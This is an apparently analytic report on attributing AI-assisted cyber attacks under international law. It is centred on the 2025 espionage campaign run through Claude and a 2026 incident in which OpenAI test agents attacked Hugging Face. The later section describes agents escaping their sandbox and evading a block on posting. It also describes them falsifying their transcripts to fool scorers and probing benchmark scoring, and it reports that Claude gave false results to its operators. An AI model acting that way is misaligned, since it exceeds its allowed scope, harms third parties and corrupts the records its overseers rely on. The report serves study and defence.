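| What the state did | Article 8, as the International Court of Justice reads it | Overall control, as in Tadić |
|---|---|---|
| Supplied the malware and some money | Not attributable | Not attributable |
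| Also helped to plan the group's activities in general | Not attributable | Attributable |
| Told the group to attack this hospital | Attributable | Attributable |
| Ran the hospital attack and could have called it off | Attributable | Attributable |
| Praised the attack afterwards | Not attributable | Not attributable |

The tests differ only in the second row, but many real arrangements may belong there. Some scholars prefer overall control for cyber operations because states often keep their ties to hackers informal and deniable. Chen and colleagues think overall control could become a special rule for cyberspace but has not done so yet. They also doubt the test would help much, because Tadić concerned organised armed groups and many hacker collectives have little organisation.

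AI agents could widen that gap. Acronis described one operator who used twelve agents to do the work of a team. Under either test, that operator is an individual, so a victim would need evidence of specific instructions or close control by a state, unless the law came to treat the software as a proxy. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) notes that the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* recognises that software can act autonomously but does not examine the legal consequences.

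Proxies can also do more than the state wanted. If the state only gave instructions, it is not responsible for conduct that clearly went beyond them. For example, if a government sends a gang to copy a ministry's files and the gang then extorts money from a hospital for itself, the government is not responsible for the extortion. But if the state had effective control of the operation, it remains responsible even when the group ignored a particular order.

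A model's country of origin matters little under any of these rules. Publishing a model for everybody to download is a much weaker link to an attack than handing malware to a chosen gang. Even if a state owns the developer, the developer's acts are not attributable to the state unless the company exercises governmental authority or the state uses it to bring about the act. In the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude, the model's developer was an American company, which linked the operator to China.

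### How much proof, and who sees it

A state that accuses another before a court has to prove its case. Chen and colleagues describe four standards of proof that international courts and tribunals use:

- *Prima facie* evidence is enough to establish a fact unless the other side rebuts it.
- A preponderance of evidence makes the claim more likely than not.
- Clear and convincing evidence makes it highly probable.
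- Proof beyond reasonable doubt leaves no rational alternative.

No single standard applies everywhere. In the Bosnian case the court wanted "fully conclusive" evidence, because the charge was genocide.

Most accusations over cyber attacks never reach a court. The accusing state judges the evidence itself and may then take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful steps meant to make the other state stop. In the prevailing view, a harsher response requires more certainty. Governments describe the required level of certainty only loosely. The Czech Republic speaks of "a sufficient degree of certainty", Estonia wants reasonable rather than absolute certainty, and Brazil warns that the difficulty of attribution does not justify lowering the standard.

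Chen and colleagues, a group of European and Chinese lawyers, disagree about whether the law sets a standard of proof outside the courts. The Europeans hold that it sets none, but that a state acts at its own risk, since countermeasures against an innocent state are themselves unlawful. The Chinese members think some minimum standard must apply, although they are unsure whether anyone can define it. The European position gives an accuser a reason to be careful, but an innocent state would still suffer the countermeasures before the accuser can be held responsible.

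Some writers would require the state where an attack began to prove its innocence, because it can examine the machines. The two teams agree that current law does not require this. Such a rule would also make it easier to frame a country, since an attacker could force it to prove its innocence just by renting a server there.

No state that has published its views says that the law requires an accuser to disclose its evidence. Russia comes closest, saying that states should not publicly blame one another without supplying technical evidence. Germany considers disclosure useful for getting an accusation accepted, but not obligatory. The US indictment over Olympic Destroyer therefore did not breach international law by leaving out how prosecutors knew what the officers had read in Moscow. The Chinese team warns that secrecy makes mistakes more likely, and more dangerous if a state retaliates.

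States may also have broken into foreign networks to get their evidence. The Chinese members of the group think a state should not base a public accusation on material it obtained illegally. The European members would allow this if the state answers separately for the intrusion. The International Court of Justice took a similar approach in its first case, *Corfu Channel* (1949). British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and the Royal Navy later swept the channel for evidence without Albania's permission. The court condemned the sweep but relied on the recovered mines as evidence.

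### Due diligence

Britain won that case without proving who had laid the mines. Albania kept a close watch on the channel, so the court concluded that it must have known about the mines, and Albania had not warned the ships. The court held that every state has a duty not to knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Under this duty, which lawyers call due diligence, a state is responsible for its own failure to act, so the claimant doesn't have to prove that the state controlled the attacker.

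The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* applies the duty to cyber operations in Rules 6 and 7. A state must take feasible measures when it knows, or should know, that someone is using its territory or government-controlled infrastructure for an operation with serious consequences for another state's rights. If a foreign government reports that a rented server is attacking its hospitals, the state might have to order the hosting company to disconnect it. The manual rejects a broader duty to monitor networks and prevent attacks in general.

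This could make due diligence especially useful against AI agents. The victim has to locate the attacking machine and notify the state, but does not have to find out whether a person or a program chose the target. Open weights limit the remedy, because even if a state has a server on its territory switched off, the operator may have another copy of the model running abroad.

States disagree about whether the duty binds them in cyberspace. In 2015 a UN group of government experts wrote, as a voluntary norm, that states "should not" knowingly allow such use of their territory. In 2021 Britain took that wording as a sign that states had not yet created a binding rule specific to cyberspace. New Zealand and Israel have expressed similar doubts. Germany, France and the Netherlands, among others, regard due diligence as binding, and the European members of Chen and colleagues' group agree that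 a state must at least stop an ongoing attack from its infrastructure.

The disagreement is mainly about whether an old rule automatically extends to a new domain. Supporters point out that the principle in *Corfu Channel* was about territory, and that servers are located on territory. Sceptics reply that governments deliberately chose the word "should", and some fear that poorer states could not meet the duty. The objection about wording is the harder one to answer. The feasibility requirement addresses much of the fear about poorer states, because a state that lacks the means to stop an attack does not breach the duty.

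Even where the duty applies, a victim may not be compensated for a breach. Bosnia received a declaration that Serbia had failed to prevent genocide, but no compensation, because Bosnia could not prove that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre. The victim of a cyber attack might have a stronger claim to compensation if the attack depended on one server and the state ignored a timely request to disconnect it.

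## The 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude: the developer identifies the operator

The rulings on proxies assume that someone has already identified the attackers. In November 2025 the identification came from an AI developer, Anthropic, which announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model, Claude, to break into companies and government agencies. Kaspersky had investigated Olympic Destroyer from the outside, starting with one infected hotel server, whereas Anthropic had the attackers' instructions on its own machines. Anthropic could describe the campaign in detail, but it published much less about why it blamed China.

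### What the humans did and what Claude did

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002. The company detected the campaign in mid-September and spent ten days banning accounts, notifying organisations and working with the authorities. The group had pursued about thirty targets in several countries, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

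The operators had built a harness around Claude Code, a version of Claude that writes and runs programs, and connected it to security tools that anyone can download. A person entered a target, and several copies of Claude then mapped its network and looked for weaknesses. After breaking in, they collected passwords, tried them on other machines and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. People intervened mainly to approve the move from scouting to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work.

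Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, based on the number, speed and pattern of the requests. At the peak, Claude was carrying out several operations per second, which no human could have directed one by one. The estimate excludes building the harness. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called that the hardest part and said humans did it, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein thought the campaign would have needed about ten people without Claude.

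Claude also gave its operators false results, such as passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so they had to check what it reported. Investigators have to check too, because a log in which Claude reports a successful login does not prove that the login succeeded. Anyone who counted victims from the logs alone would probably count too many.

The campaign falls in the middle of the scale of autonomy because humans still picked the targets. In The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute similarly said that "human orchestration still anchors key elements".

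### What a provider can and cannot see

Each victim could see only its own network, where the signs were faint. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* points out that the scans and commands resembled what a busy in-house engineer might run. Anthropic could see all thirty targets at once, including those that the group failed to breach and that may never have noticed the attempt. Investigators can infer more about an attacker's interests from a full list of targets than from any single victim. The prompts also showed what the operators wanted from the data, since a request to sort stolen files by intelligence value suggests espionage rather than ransom.

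The provider can also work out the operators' working hours, which the use of an agent tends to hide from the victim. The harness in this campaign paused for human approval, and Anthropic could see when people were using the accounts. Klein said the group mostly worked from nine to six and took weekends off.

Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude. Irregular warns that an operator can divide a campaign among several companies' models, so each company would see only part of it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds, in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that more sophisticated attackers may choose another provider or an open model to avoid monitoring. The attackers a provider catches are therefore not representative of attackers in general.

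An account may also belong to someone other than its user. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that let a program use a paying customer's account. The activist's requests were mixed in with the key owners' own. An investigator who relied on the billing records would have blamed the key owners for the hacking.

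The employer is even harder to identify. In another case from the 2026 report, Anthropic traced about seventy fake news sites to a French advertising agency but could not confirm which customers had ordered the articles. It did link a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic to an organisation reportedly controlled by Russia's foreign intelligence service. That investigation began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project whose reporting independently confirmed the identities of the people involved. The model's logs could show what the propagandist wrote, but Anthropic needed outside research to help establish who the work was for.

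### From "Chinese" to "state-sponsored"

In its November report, Anthropic attributed the campaign to China without explaining how it had reached that conclusion. Klein gave CyberScoop some reasons and said there was more he could not disclose. A month later Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, gave similar reasons in sworn testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). Graham said the company had "high confidence" in its conclusion.

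Anthropic concluded both that the operators were Chinese and that a state was behind them. The table shows how well each clue supports each claim. The ratings are judgements based on what Anthropic has made public, and its private evidence may be stronger.

| Clue | Support for "Chinese" | Support for "state-sponsored" |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure that overlapped with that of earlier Chinese state-backed groups | Strong, if outsiders could not use it | Moderate, since a group can share servers without sharing an employer |
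| Targets that suited China's Ministry of State Security | Moderate | Moderate, since a freelancer hoping to sell secrets might choose the same ones |
| Chinese office hours, with lunch breaks and free weekends | Weak, since Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan share the time zone | Weak, since private companies keep office hours too |
| No activity during a Chinese holiday | Moderate | Weak |
| Signs that the group handed its access to other teams | None | Moderate, since it suggests a larger organisation |

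The strength of the attribution depends heavily on the infrastructure. In the Olympic case, the attackers' use of NordVPN proved little because anybody could subscribe to it. Graham told Congress that GTG-1002 hid its connections behind a private network that it controlled, which would be a far more distinctive clue, but Anthropic has not published enough detail for others to judge how distinctive it was. Others could check the holiday more easily, using a calendar, but neither Klein nor Graham named it when explaining the attribution.

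In a later case, a group looked like an intelligence unit, but there was no proof that it was one. The 2026 report describes GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that targeted about fifty organisations, including government agencies in several regions. The group also used thirteen agents to gather public material that matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, such as US military publications. The operators probably lived in Changsha, and two of them were undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another.

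Anthropic identified no state employer or official order in that case. The students may have been working for an agency, hoping to impress one, or collecting material to sell. All the victims of their hands-on break-ins were inside China, which is unusual for foreign espionage. Although Anthropic had learned far more about these people than it has revealed about GTG-1002, it was still unclear who, if anyone, had sent them.

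In its November 2025 report, Anthropic stressed that GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally coordinated, which suggested a state operator. Ten months later, in its 2026 report, it wrote that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", because individuals with agents could now run campaigns that used to need a team. GTG-1002 was an early example of that change, so its scale is weak evidence that a government paid for it.

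Together, the disclosed clues make Chinese operators likely. It is reasonable to infer state backing from the infrastructure and the targets, but outsiders cannot verify the more important of those two clues.

### China's denial and the missing evidence

On 14 November Lin Jian, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said he was unfamiliar with the report and that China opposed hacking, and criticised "accusations made without evidence", The Star reported. A government would probably say this whether or not it was involved, so the denial proves little. But some Western security researchers also complained about the lack of evidence.

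British researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, so other investigators could not use it to look for the same attackers. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* objected that defenders had not even received an "attribution hint". The news site BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer, according to an article preserved by the AI Incident Database.

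Klein replied that Anthropic had given indicators to technology companies, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. This partly answers the criticism, because those recipients could compare the indicators with their own records, but China and independent researchers still cannot test the accusation. Publishing the indicators might have shown that GTG-1002 used the same servers as an earlier group, but not who paid the operators.

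Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack but wanted to know how often humans had intervened and how reliable Claude's work had been. Those details would help defenders. A record of human interventions would also help assign responsibility, because it would show how much of the campaign people controlled.

Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought that some aspects of the operation did not fit a Chinese group interested purely in espionage. Saade argued that such a group could have used a private model, and that by choosing an American company likely to catch it, the group must have wanted to be seen. Saade suggested that Beijing's hackers may have been showing Washington what they could do. The choice looks less strange now that the 2026 report has described another group using Claude for espionage. That group's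 activity matched that of Midnight Blizzard, which Western agencies attribute to Russian foreign intelligence. Claude's skill at programming is a simpler explanation than a wish for publicity, which is also hard to reconcile with the first group's efforts to hide its connections.

Anthropic stood to gain from this attribution. A company whose safeguards have failed looks better if the attacker was a formidable state, and Graham used the case in the same testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. These interests are a reason to check the evidence, but hardly a reason to think the company invented it. Anthropic also published facts that made its product look bad, such as Claude's false results.

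Anthropic was more open in its 2026 report, which included indicators of compromise for several campaigns and was largely applauded by security experts, according to Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*. The report called the 2025 campaign "suspected state-sponsored", which is weaker than the earlier "high confidence", although the change may only be loose wording. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, is also cautious. Its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, attributes the operation to a "likely China nexus espionage actor".

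Politicians, by contrast, accepted the attribution. When the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited Anthropic to testify, its letter cited the company's report for the claim that the group was state-sponsored. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said that "the Chinese government just launched" the first known AI-powered cyber attack on the United States, and cited the attack in opposing chip sales to China. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* makes a milder shift toward certainty, beginning with what Anthropic "assessed" and ending by referring to a state-sponsored campaign as an established fact. None of these statements added evidence, so they should not count as confirmation.

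### What Article 8 would require

"State-sponsored" has no fixed meaning in law. Graham called the group sponsored by, backed by and affiliated with the Chinese Communist Party, while the November report referred to the Chinese state. Threat analysts can use such terms for a ministry's own officers, for contractors or for hackers whom officials merely encourage, and the law treats these groups very differently.

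If the operators were officers of the Ministry of State Security acting in that capacity, their conduct would be China's under Article 4, and nobody would need to prove control. If they were private hackers, money and tools from the state would not be enough under the International Court of Justice's reading of Article 8. A state that wanted to hold China responsible would need further facts:

- who the operators were, and which officials or agencies they dealt with;
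- whether that relationship covered this campaign, rather than only earlier attacks that used the same servers;
- what the officials asked for, such as break-ins at particular organisations or the theft of particular data;
- failing such instructions, whether officials directed or controlled these specific intrusions, for example by choosing the targets or being able to call off an attack;
- if the case rests on instructions alone, whether the operators stayed within them.

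Anthropic's public evidence establishes none of these. Its private logs could still be very useful, because they recorded when a human approved an attack or decided what to steal. If an intelligence agency could show that that person was taking orders from a ministry, the logs would connect the orders to individual break-ins. Few investigators of human hacking teams have had such a precise record of who decided what and when. But other evidence is needed to link the account to a person, and the person to an official.

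A legal claim would require a breach of international law as well as attribution. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* takes the view that cyber espionage in peacetime does not in itself violate international law, although the way a state carries it out may do so. China could therefore dispute that it had acted unlawfully even if the campaign were legally attributable to it.

To close the accounts, Anthropic needed to know only that they were being used for break-ins, not who was behind them. A private company can also name a state on whatever evidence satisfies it, and a mistake would mainly damage its reputation. A government that relied on the same report to justify countermeasures would also take a legal risk.

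### An autonomous agent with a human in charge

Earlier in 2025 Anthropic had dealt with a simpler case, which it calls GTG-2002. A criminal used Claude Code to steal data from 17 organisations and extort them. The criminal chose the victims and demanded the ransoms, and Anthropic later wrote that humans were "very much still in the loop". Responsibility could be assigned without a theory of state control, because the extortionist had an obvious motive and was directing the attack.

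GTG-1002's operators intervened much less often, but they made the same kind of decisions. They chose the organisations, approved the attacks and decided what to keep. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but this gives the operators almost no defence, because a person's share of the labour is a poor measure of their responsibility. A burglar who hires somebody to pick the lock and carry out the safe is still responsible for the burglary.

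Running the attack through Claude may even make the case against the operators easier to prove. In a team of ten hackers, each member can claim that someone else chose the victim or gave the order. Graham's preliminary estimate was that Claude let one human operator do the work of such a team, which leaves fewer people to share the blame. That operator also had to put the decisions into writing on someone else's server.

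The operators' knowledge is more open to dispute. Someone who spends ten minutes reviewing four hours of work knows mainly what is in Claude's summary, and some of those summaries were false. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude created a hidden account in a victim's database before a human reviewed the results. The operator could hardly deny responsibility for that step, because it served the theft the operator had started. The operator would be harder to blame if Claude had attacked an organisation that nobody had listed, but Graham testified that the targets were consistent with the operators' instructions.

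A state behind such an operator gains more from the agent's autonomy than the operator does. When software replaces nine members of a team, investigators lose nine people who might talk, make a mistake online or appear in an intercepted message to a ministry. The logs of a hosted model can make up for much of that loss by showing what the operator did, but they are unlikely to show who gave the operator the job unless the operator told Claude.

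## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: an attack whose source did not know it was the source

Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign in its own logs and then notified the victims. In July 2026, by contrast, the victim was the first to report the attack, when the model host Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days after that, the two companies worked out that the agent had come from OpenAI's tests.

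### The evidence at Hugging Face

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it had more than 17,000 recorded events and a good idea of how the intruder worked. Thousands of small actions had come from many short-lived computing environments, and the agent seemed to run on a harness for security research. But the company did not know which model the agent used. The attacker might have tricked a hosted model into breaking its rules or used an unrestricted open-weight model. Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, and its disclosure named no suspect.

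According to Hugging Face's technical timeline of 27 July, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, staff retrieved some of the agent's logs while shutting it out and matched them with the company's own. The retrieved logs were on an outside machine the agent had used as a base. The agent had disguised much of its traffic. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an analysis by the IT company noze, notes that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff recovered after reproducing the agent's encoding.

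Tracing the infrastructure did not help identify the attack's source. The Olympic attackers had rented a server, but according to noze, this agent never set up one of its own. It exchanged commands and results through public services, such as text-sharing sites and datasets on Hugging Face itself. It also used other people's accounts, whose credentials it had found exposed on the internet. These accounts led to people who had nothing to do with the attack, although Chocron and colleagues are right that agents use the same kinds of accounts as people.

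In hindsight, the best clue was what the agent took. The only customer content it reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two benchmarks that test how well AI models can hack. These would be of little use to an ordinary thief but might help a model taking the test. An agent's target can reveal the task a human gave it, even when no human chose the target. But many organisations test models, so this clue could have narrowed the list of suspects without identifying one.

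### The matches of 20 July

OpenAI described its side of the investigation in a technical report on 26 August. After learning of the breach, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July. On 19 July a security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment, and staff traced it to a run of ExploitGym. Agents taking the test had escaped the environment meant to isolate them and reached the internet, but nothing yet connected them with Hugging Face.

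The next day, staff examined files that the agents had stored in an account on an outside service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. They found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident. Hugging Face also reported that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

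OpenAI's agents held credentials that Hugging Face's intruder had also taken. OpenAI's report says only that this made it "possible" that the two incidents were the same, which is fair. Stolen credentials can be passed from one person to another, and the agents had found some Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset, where anyone could have found them. Two separate intruders might have held the same credentials, much as two intruders had used the same weakness at Trivy.

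The storage account made it much less likely that there were two separate intruders, because both would have had to choose the same hiding place. But it did not identify the attacker, because it belonged to a customer of the storage service whose credentials were already public. An investigator who trusted the name on the account would have blamed a bystander.

Only the server name pointed to OpenAI. A forger could have planted it, as the Olympic attackers did when they copied a header from Lazarus malware. But the forger would have had to know what OpenAI called a machine inside its research environment, and to put the matching credentials where OpenAI's staff would find them. The three matches made it very likely that the attack had passed through OpenAI's systems.

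The three matches could not show who was using those systems. A hacker who had broken into OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there could have left the same matches. To rule that out, OpenAI needed its records of the test, which linked the commands to agents it had started itself.

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion. This admission is stronger evidence than the accusations against Russia and China, which both countries denied, because OpenAI had good reason to prefer another culprit. OpenAI did advertise the models' "state-of-the-art cyber capabilities" in the announcement, so it may have had something to gain from the claim, but Hugging Face had found the server name and the storage account in its own investigation.

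The discovery depended on luck. Agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure set off the alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI says those attacks played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, when Hugging Face cut them off, OpenAI might have had no reason to investigate.

### Signs since the spring

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to notice. Its investigators later traced related activity back to May, when agents in training began leaving one another notes on a shared internal server. On 13 May an agent looking for a missing file tried a Hugging Face user's exposed credential. On 26 May other agents reached the internet and used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence linking the 26 May activity, which it says came from an unrelated research workload, to the July intrusion.

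An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged agents scanning the network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded the shared server. OpenAI took it offline and, as Fortune (2026) reported, revoked the agents' ability to post messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents found another way to post within about a day.

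Sources give different starting dates because they date different events. Willison's timeline, which relies on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, begins on 7 May with the start of a training run. OpenAI's later report dates the first message to 12 May but lists a file that an agent wrote to the server on 20 April. Hugging Face's reconstruction begins on 9 July because it covers the intrusion, not every earlier use of its customers' credentials by OpenAI's agents.

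### How many agents, and for how long

OpenAI also let in outside reviewers, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so most took no part.

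Hugging Face, by contrast, referred to a single agent. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* explains that the company also corrected its account of how long the attack had lasted. The figures in the table differ mainly because they measure different parts of the attack.

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 17,600 actions | Attacker actions that Hugging Face could recover, from 9 to 13 July | Hugging Face, quoted by Schneier |
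| About four and a half days | The whole recovered campaign, including preparation elsewhere | Hugging Face, cited by Dubach |
| About two and a half days | Activity inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, cited by Dubach |
| About 1,200 agents | Agents that took part in the main message board, from 8 to 13 July | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 700 agents | Agents on the board that joined the attack | Wijk and colleagues |
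| More than 70,000 items | Messages and files on the board, with each file counted once | Wijk and colleagues |
| About 1.2 million entries | The same board, with every fragment of a file counted separately | Wijk and colleagues |

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* cites a Reuters report that the attacker remained unidentified for about a week. That fits the period from 13 July, when Hugging Face cut off access, to 20 July.

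The difference between one agent and 700 reflects what a victim can see. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* excerpts an early version of Hugging Face's own timeline, in which the company marvelled that the agent kept rebuilding its tools in each new environment. The message board may partly explain this. Agents passed files, stolen credentials and unfinished work to one another, so a newcomer could continue where another had stopped, and many agents could look to Hugging Face like one very persistent intruder.

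Some details still conflict. Hugging Face dates the first recovered command with administrator rights on the outside machine to 04:01 UTC on 9 July, while OpenAI dates its first confirmed one to 11:34. Gaps in either company's logs could explain this. The records agree well on the overall course of the attack. Hugging Face counted 7,677 actions on 11 July, more than on any other day, and messages on the agents' board also peaked that day. Early on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, and Hugging Face counted about half as many actions that day as on 11 July.

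### Two models, one operator

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July named the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and mentioned a more capable, unreleased model. The technical report attributes most of the intrusion to the latter, an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. This model carried out the main chain of break-ins and reached Hugging Face's private code, cloud accounts and internal messaging system.

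Sol's part was smaller. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server and collected limited information, but the system blocked its attempts to go further. Others read or copied small amounts of private data. These agents ran with fewer safeguards than the public version of Sol, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how that version would behave.

Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95 percent of the attacking agents used the internal model and about 5 percent used Sol, although they cannot rule out a small contribution from other models. Sol's share is larger when measured by contact with the message board. In one set of 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected because they mentioned the board, 122, or about 10 percent, came from Sol.

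Neither percentage measures how much each model contributed to the result. One Sol agent read protected data with a credential it had found on the board. If the agent that obtained the credential ran on the internal model, both models contributed to that act. The division makes little difference to who is responsible here, because OpenAI developed and operated both models. If the models had come from different companies, investigators would have had to decide how much weight to give to obtaining the credential and how much to using it.

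On 19 July, agents running a third model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on OpenAI's server and used them to regain control of it. This model belonged to the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but had different later training. OpenAI had said that Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face intrusion. The report is consistent with that statement, because the third model took part only in the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Attribution therefore needs to identify the specific model, not just its family.

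The agents had trouble telling one another apart too. They chose their own names on the board, and nothing stopped one from posting under another's. On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally impersonated another and triggered an unwanted action. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, and the reviewers counted 429 signed messages. A signature could show that the same agent had written two messages, but not which model that agent ran on. To find that out, the reviewers had to trace the messages back to OpenAI's transcripts.

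### The correction of 30 July

The agents' base was an outside machine that ran on the platform of Modal, a cloud company, and belonged to one of Modal's customers. On 29 July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited a source who linked the machine to CyberGym, the project behind the ExploitGym benchmark. This link might have made the benchmark's makers look like participants in the attack.

A day later Hugging Face corrected its account of the third parties. ExploitGym's maintainers had no role in running OpenAI's test, and their infrastructure was not involved. Dubach reports that an unknown party had set up the software on the outside machine and labelled it CyberGym, although it included a feature that the original lacks. The label, like the line on hackerbot-claw's profile, was not evidence of who was responsible. Modal said the agents had compromised only the customer's space on its platform, not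 the platform itself.

Hugging Face also became more cautious about what the agents had taken. In an early version of its timeline, it called the contents of the five datasets "challenge solutions", but it later corrected this to say only that the datasets' names and files suggest a connection to the benchmarks' challenges and solutions. The correction weakens the simplest explanation of the agents' motive, that they broke in to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, but an AI model did much of the work of classifying motives, and the reviewers had little time to check it.

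OpenAI found that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. They used one as a relay and staging point and another to store data, and only read from the other two. An investigator who had only Hugging Face's evidence would naturally have suspected the owners of the relay and storage accounts.

### Records that agents had falsified

Most of what the reviewers know comes from transcripts, which record an agent's reasoning, its commands and the results. But some agents had learned to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, or to replace the real result with an invented one. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST".

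Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7 percent. Every case they found was a small and obvious experiment. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts, although OpenAI used no such scorer. The reviewers found very little sign that agents were trying to deceive human investigators. They could not rule out subtler forgeries, and a successful one would be hard to spot by design. An agent left visible traces in its transcript when it set up the trick, but these did not necessarily show what it did afterwards.

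OpenAI's report is more reassuring. It acknowledges that models tried to tamper with their records, but says that none of the attempts OpenAI observed affected the logs "that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Both accounts could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts the reviewers received, or if OpenAI was describing different attempts, but neither report settles this. OpenAI's assurance also covers only the tampering it noticed, so it does not rule out the subtler forgeries that worried the reviewers.

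In the 2025 espionage campaign, an investigator could check Claude's false claims against the recorded output of its commands. In the 2026 attack, the agents could alter the recorded output. A forged entry could have hidden a particular act, but not the fact that OpenAI was running the agent.

The best check is a record that the agent could not access. Hugging Face had retrieved logs from a machine on which the agents had administrator rights, so those logs alone were not fully trustworthy. Matching them with its platform's records gave more reason to trust them. The victim's logs are also a useful check when the developer has full transcripts, because they can reveal an action that a transcript leaves out.

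### What the reviewers could check

The reviewers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the review period, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the training incidents in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. The reviewers could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not question the internal model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers.

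OpenAI supplied more data when the reviewers pointed out gaps. To check the final set of transcripts, the reviewers picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that agents in the set were responsible for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board, although many transcripts lacked small parts.

The three reviewers had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyse it. The reviewers caught several errors and warned that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. They noticed no deliberate deception but were not confident that they would have detected it.

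OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the review. The reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

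These limits matter more for the details than for the attribution. The review used data from OpenAI and did not set out to confirm OpenAI's report. It is good evidence of how the agents worked together, but the independent evidence that they belonged to OpenAI comes mainly from Hugging Face.

### What only OpenAI's records could show

Hugging Face could prove that an agent had attacked it, but it needed OpenAI to establish whose agent it was. Even if Hugging Face had recognised the server name earlier, it could not have known from its logs what anyone had told the agents to do, so it could not have ruled out that a criminal had ordered the attack. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The instructions, which the reviewers could see, assigned ExploitGym tasks and told each agent to use only a specified weakness in its target.

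Schneier asked readers to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and predicted that this would have caused an international crisis. Until 20 July, Hugging Face could not have ruled out a Chinese model. A government that wanted to blame a rival could have pointed to the sophistication of the attack, with no developer's records available to contradict it.

But the records could reveal the attack only if somebody read them. OpenAI was the developer, operator and host, so no other party could have seen more of the attack as it happened. At the time, though, it was not monitoring agents' reasoning as they worked in these tests. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses, which does this, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

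## The exploit_agent intrusions, 2026: attackers who run models themselves

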